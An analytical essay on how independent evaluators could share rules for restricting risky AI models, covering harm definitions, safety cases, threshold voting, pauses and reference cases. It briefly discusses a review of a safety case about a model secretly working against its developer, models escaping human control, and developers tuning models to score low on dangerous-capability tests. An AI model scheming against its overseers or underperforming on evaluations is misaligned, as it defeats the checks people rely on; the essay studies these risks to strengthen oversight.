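Two evaluators should be able to apply the rule's definition of harm separately and get the same answer. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, Anthropic has shown US lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping human control. These numbers and causes are fairly precise, but "imminently" is vague because one evaluator might take it to mean a 5% chance within a month and another a 50% chance within a week.

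Six outside reviewers ran into this problem when they examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly working against its developer's intentions. Google DeepMind's paper didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). An attack that killed 60 people and did little other damage would count under Anthropic's draft bill but not under this definition. Stelling and colleagues similarly criticised OpenAI's definition for not specifying how many deaths or grave injuries it means by "thousands".

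The rule must also specify whether its damage limit applies to each incident or to the yearly total. If a model helped criminals commit 20,000 frauds of $100,000 each, the damage would total $2 billion, but each fraud would be far below the $1 billion limit.

### A safety case as the common evidence file

Evaluators who have read different documents may disagree without knowing why, so a shared rule needs a common evidence file. A safety case could serve as one. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts:

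1. The objective defines "safe enough". In their example, the model must have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
2. The argument explains why the model meets the objective, for example because it lacks the abilities it would need to cause such an event.
3. The evidence supports each step of the argument. It can include test results, expert opinions and reports from people who tried to misuse the model.
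4. The scope covers who will have access, which safeguards will apply and how long the argument holds. Their example allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, after which the developer must write a new safety case.

The developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-maker. Readers start by assuming the model is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against release. A safety case also helps evaluators find the source of a disagreement. If one believes a filter blocks 98% of dangerous requests and another believes it blocks only 80%, they can identify that claim and test it.

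Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics think safety cases give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. Practitioners in other industries mostly consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence for either view.

The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, yet the reviewers still couldn't tell whether the company had used the document to decide on a release or had written it only as research. They also couldn't tell how long the argument would remain valid, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A shared rule could require every safety case to answer these questions on its first page. It should also require developers to give evaluators the safety case well before the planned release, since reviews of that size by three groups would take about a person-year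 in total.

### Estimates, grades or verdicts

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carla read the same safety case for a new model. Each estimates the probability that a general release would lead, within a year, to a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Ana's estimate is 2%, Ben's is 6% and Carla's is 15%.

Ana and Ben would appear to agree if they reported only whether the risk was above 10%, although Ben's estimate is three times Ana's. A grade covering everything from 5% to 20% would hide the difference between Ben and Carla, whose estimates are on opposite sides of 10%. Grades are therefore safe to use only if their boundaries match the thresholds for action. It would be simpler to ask each evaluator for a probability, the lowest and highest figures they consider plausible, and the claims in the safety case that mattered most. Anyone who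 needs a grade can work it out from the probability.

### Who sets the cost ratio?

Ana, Ben and Carla may know more about the model than anyone else, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how much danger the public should accept. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society who should set thresholds and how companies should use them (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

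| Statement | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| A strict rule should apply once a model exceeds a risk threshold | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

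The experts rejected company control much more firmly than government control. Their average answer on a strict rule, such as a ban on releasing any model above the threshold, was zero, which could mean either that most were neutral or that they were split between support and opposition. Schuett and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear view mainly to unreliable risk estimates. They also warn that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The experts answered well before the incidents of 2026, so their views may have changed.

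In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) argue that government, academia and civil society must help set and oversee thresholds. They point out that food and drug companies don't decide for themselves whether their products are safe enough. They also doubt the independence of industry bodies that get nearly all their funding from leading developers.

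The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, prefers capability thresholds for now, but it agrees that setting risk thresholds would involve difficult value judgements and calls for a discussion among many stakeholders. So it doesn't claim that companies should settle this question alone, although it would give them a larger role than the Berkeley researchers would.

Others want the government to set binding standards. A September 2026 letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the US Senate to give the government that power. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported in December that Democrats would have a new opportunity to legislate when they retook Congress.

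A reasonable arrangement would be for a public body to consult widely and then publish a cost ratio for each kind of harm and restriction. Evaluators would supply only the probabilities.

### How the combining rule changes the outcome

The table shows what would happen to the model at three thresholds for action, which correspond to cost ratios of 99, 19 and 9.

| Threshold for action | Any one can restrict | Majority needed to restrict | All three needed to restrict |
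| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| 5% | Restrict | Restrict | Release |
| 10% | Restrict | Release | Release |

At a 1% threshold, the combining rule makes no difference. At 5%, Ana's low estimate is enough to release the model if restriction requires unanimity. At 10%, Carla's high estimate is enough to restrict it if any one evaluator can do so.

The majority rule gives the same result as comparing the median estimate, 6%, with the threshold. The average, about 7.7%, would lead to the same decisions here. But Carla could raise the average to almost 23% by reporting 60% instead of 15%, while the median would stay at 6%. The median is therefore safer if evaluators might exaggerate.

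The median is also a fair summary here because Ana, Ben and Carla read the same evidence. If each had instead started from a risk of 2% and run an independent test, the same three estimates would imply a combined risk of about 36%, above every threshold in the table. If all three had started from 6%, the combined risk would be only about 5%. So the rule should require evaluators to report both their starting and final risk estimates.

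### From limited access to withdrawal

The rule should offer a range of restrictions, from extra monitoring to withdrawal. Withdrawing a model generally requires stronger evidence than withholding it from release, because people may already rely on it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that existing frameworks give little guidance on who may use a model after it reaches a capability threshold. It proposes using the same thresholds to assign different users to different levels of access.

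Anterola and colleagues offer a way to compare these options. For each kind of attack, they estimate

added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage from a success. For example, if 1,000 attempts a year each did $10 million of damage when they succeeded, and a model raised the success rate from 2% to 3%, the added harm would be $100 million. They then multiply this figure by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. General access through the developer's own servers counts as 1. Limited access counts as less than 1, and published weights can count as more than 1.

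If limiting access to vetted customers reduced the risk by 80%, the three estimates in the invented case would fall to 0.4%, 1.2% and 3%. With a threshold of 5%, Ana, Ben and Carla would disagree about a general release but would all accept limited access.

Real restrictions may have to do much more. In Anterola and colleagues' illustrative calculation for hacking, a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would cause more than $1 billion of added damage a year unless safeguards cut its effective exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be under general access. They chose many of the inputs themselves, so the exact figure is unreliable. The calculation still suggests that "limited access" should mean a measured reduction in dangerous use, because a list of approved customers might achieve little by itself.

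### Pausing for further tests

The evaluators can agree on a temporary restriction even if they never agree about the risk. Suppose the developer could pause the release for a month while the evaluators run another test. The test flags 80% of dangerous models, meaning those whose release would lead to the defined harm, and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Permanently withholding a safe model causes a loss of 100 units, and pausing it for a month causes a loss of 5. At a threshold of 10%, releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 900.

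If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected costs are:

- release now: 900 × p
- withhold permanently: 100 × (1 − p)
- pause, then follow the test: (5 + 0.1 × 100) × (1 − p) + 0.2 × 900 × p

| Evaluator | Release now | Withhold permanently | Pause and test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana (2%) | 18.0 | 98.0 | 18.3 |
| Ben (6%) | 54.0 | 94.0 | 24.9 |
| Carla (15%) | 135.0 | 85.0 | 39.8 |

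Ben would release the model and Carla would withhold it if those were the only options. If pausing is also an option, both would choose it, and Ana is almost indifferent between pausing and releasing. Pausing is the best choice for anyone whose estimate is between about 2% and 32%.

Repeating the calculation at the other thresholds gives the outcomes below. The group takes the strictest action that enough evaluators support, and a vote to withhold also counts as support for a pause.

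| Threshold for action | Any one | Majority | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Withhold | Withhold | Pause |
| 5% | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| 10% | Pause | Pause | Release |

With a threshold of 5%, the combining rule no longer matters. With a threshold of 1%, Ben and Carla would withhold the model without waiting for the test, because even a good result would leave their estimates above the threshold.

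| Evaluator | Before the test | If the test does not flag the model | If it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 2% | 0.5% | 14% |
| Ben | 6% | 1.4% | 34% |
| Carla | 15% | 3.8% | 59% |

After either result, all three would make the same decision at a threshold of 5% or 10%. This depends on having a good test and agreeing on how good it is, which Anthropic and the US government probably didn't do in the case of Fable. With a weaker test that flagged 60% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, Carla's estimate would still be just above 10% if the model wasn't flagged, and Ana's would be only 3% if it was.

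### Deadlines and lifting a restriction

When evaluators restrict a model, they should state what evidence would justify lifting the restriction, who will judge it and by when, because a pause with no end date can become a ban that nobody decided on. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days and ended after Anthropic had trained a new classifier and made further commitments. A shared rule could set out conditions like these at the start.

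Under Anthropic's draft bill, an evaluator that found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would take the evidence to a federal judge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that no other agency could suspend a model. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

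The rule also has to specify what happens if the deadline passes before the tests are finished. If the restriction lapses automatically, the developer can end it by withholding access until the deadline. If it continues automatically, the evaluators have no reason to hurry. A fairer rule would let the restriction lapse if the evaluators had full access and still didn't finish, and extend it if the developer failed to give them access.

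The number of tests also matters, as it does in clinical trials. If a developer can retest until it gets a good result, the test is much weaker, so evaluators should fix the number of attempts in advance and count all the results.

Finally, if a restriction applies whenever the estimate is above 10%, noise in the estimates could switch it on and off. Lifting it only when the estimate falls below 8% would make this less likely, but would keep some acceptable models restricted for longer.

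### Recording disagreement

Under a majority rule with a threshold of 10% and no option to pause, Carla would lose the vote. The group should still record her estimate and her reasons, because she may have noticed something that the others missed. The AI Evaluator Forum has asked companies to let evaluators publish such differences, and a shared rule could also specify what evaluators should record.

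*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) provides useful questions for people who rely on a safety case. They have to say which claims matter to the decision, which they could remove without changing it, and what would be lost by declining or delaying. They also have to imagine that the decision has proved unsafe six months later and explain what they might have misjudged. If Ana, Ben and Carla each answered these questions before the vote, anyone could later check whose worries had been justified.

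Google DeepMind's outside reviewers said which steps of the company's argument they doubted. If Carla did the same, the developer could answer a specific objection, such as her belief that users will get past a filter, rather than a general complaint that the model is unsafe.

The rule could also give dissenters a limited power to delay the decision. For example, it might let any evaluator whose estimate was above the threshold demand a two-week review of new evidence, after which the majority would decide. This would give Carla time to persuade the others without letting her block the model indefinitely.

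### Reference cases

Evaluators could discover many of their differences before a real decision by scoring the same set of reference cases. Food inspectors in King County did something similar when they discussed short cases about food left at room temperature. None of the AI proposals described here includes such an exercise, but trying one would take little effort.

Evaluators should judge two kinds of case. In the first, they would be told the risk and decide only whether to restrict the model, which would reveal each evaluator's threshold. In the second, they would read a file of evidence and give both a probability and a decision. The table gives invented answers.

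| Reference case | Ana | Ben | Carla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The risk is 3% | Release | Release | Release |
| The risk is 8% | Release | Restrict | Restrict |
| File of test results, risk not stated | 3%, release | 4%, release | 10%, restrict |

Ana's threshold is above 8%, while Ben's and Carla's are between 3% and 8%. Ben and Carla disagree about the file because they interpret the evidence differently. If the rule sets a common threshold of 5%, Ana needs to know that she has been using a higher threshold, and Ben and Carla need to compare how they read test results.

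A larger set of reference files could show whether one evaluator always gives higher estimates. Carla's 15% for the new model corresponds to odds 8.6 times as high as Ana's 2%. If Carla's odds were typically 3 times Ana's on the reference files, that habit would leave a factor of about 2.9 unexplained. In that case, she probably saw something unusual in this model, and the group should ask her what. The exercise wouldn't show whether Ana or Carla was usually right, because most reference cases would have no known outcome.

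Past evaluations could supply realistic files. Anterola and colleagues report how often models completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In ten attempts each, Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded, GPT-5.5 succeeded twice and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded six times. An evaluator who would restrict a model after two successes has a lower cut-off than one who would wait for six. Evaluators could answer without knowing which company made each model, so that their opinion of the company wouldn't influence them.

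### Are the estimates precise enough?

The risk estimates in a shared rule may look far more exact than they are. GPT-5.5's two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any numerical threshold. The limit of 1 in 10 million in Buhl and colleagues' example is even harder to support, because nobody has evidence that could distinguish a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in a million.

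Even a simple trigger can be less reliable than it seems. Anterola and colleagues would require extra safeguards when a model's success rate on the simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of its confidence interval is above zero. They intend this to prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter, but any success puts the lower end above zero (at about 0.25% for one success in ten attempts), so in practice the condition means "at least one success". A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time, so two evaluators who each ran ten attempts would reach different results 48% of the time. If each ran 50 attempts, each would have only an 8% chance of seeing no successes.

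Evaluators who give only a verdict, without numbers, still face this uncertainty, because the verdict depends on the same guesses. Many decisions also don't require precise estimates. In the invented case with a 10% threshold, any estimate between about 2% and 32% leads to a pause. If the evaluators can't tell whether the risk is inside that range, the rule should specify a default action and what further evidence to collect. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* similarly recommends combining several kinds of evidence while no perfect method exists.

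### Could developers tune their models to pass?

A developer that knows the test can train a model to do badly on it while leaving the dangerous ability largely intact. Schuett and colleagues' experts agreed that thresholds are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target (1.20). They were even more worried that companies would play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44).

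A developer could lower a model's score without changing the model by letting it process fewer tokens (pieces of text) during the test. On the simulated network attack, performance improved by up to 59% when a model could process 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. Anterola and colleagues would fix the token budget, the supporting software and the number of attempts in advance.

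Evaluators can also keep some tests secret and choose among them only after training ends. If a developer responds to the rule by actually removing the dangerous ability, the rule has worked. A model that falls just short of the threshold is harder to deal with, which is one reason to keep a safety margin.

### What if every evaluator makes the same mistake?

If the safety case leaves out an important danger, Ana, Ben and Carla may all overlook it. The extra test in the invented case could also mislead all three, because it misses 20% of dangerous models. After such a miss, they would all agree to release the model, whether the threshold was 5% or 10%.

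Google DeepMind's outside reviewers reduced this risk by first reading the safety case separately, then working out for themselves how the model might cause harm. Google DeepMind had argued that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to do severe damage. The reviewers found two counterexamples that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion limit for severe harm, but the damage from CrowdStrike's update was probably well above that limit.

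A shared rule could require every evaluator to contribute at least one test or argument that isn't in the developer's file. It could also divide the work among organisations with different expertise, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends. Evaluators would still share some blind spots, especially about abilities that nobody has thought to test.

### The cost of delay

Restricting a safe model can do harm. A model that finds software flaws, for example, could help defenders repair them, so delaying its release might leave some systems open to attack for longer. The cost ratio should include these losses, and whoever sets it should estimate them as carefully as the harm from a dangerous release.

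If the month's pause caused a loss of 30 units instead of 5, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 5.3%. Ana would then clearly prefer to release the model, Ben would narrowly prefer to pause, and Carla would still pause. The argument about delay is therefore strong when the risk is low and much weaker when it is higher. Giving defenders early access could preserve much of the benefit while the tests continue. The rule should also limit how often evaluators can extend a pause, because ten pauses that each lose 5 units would together lose half as much as never releasing a safe model.

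### Which country's values?

Governments may disagree about the cost ratio even if they accept the same estimates. If one country's threshold is 1% and another's is 10%, a model with a 6% risk will go on sale in the second country. If the model then caused a cyberattack or epidemic, the harm could spread to the first country, so its people would bear a risk that their government had rejected.

There is some support for a common approach. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that 27 countries and the EU signed a statement at the Seoul summit, where 16 developers also made safety commitments. Experts in Schuett and colleagues' study agreed that thresholds should be internationally harmonised (1.14). But it is much harder to agree on how many deaths would justify delaying a valuable product than to agree to have thresholds.

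Countries could begin by agreeing on the definition of harm, the safety case and the tests, and publish their different cost ratios. They could then agree on a minimum, such as restricting any model with an estimated risk of harm above 10%, and let each country be stricter at home. The minimum would probably reflect what the most lenient participant would accept, so cautious countries would get less protection than they want, but this would still be better for them than having no limit abroad.

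For the worst harms, governments might agree more easily on red lines, which are abilities that no model may have regardless of its safeguards. In 2024, Western and Chinese scientists proposed red lines that included substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction and autonomously carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. Red lines would not require a shared cost ratio, but governments would still have to agree on what "substantially" and "serious" mean. Countries without AI developers would also need a say, since their people could be among the victims.
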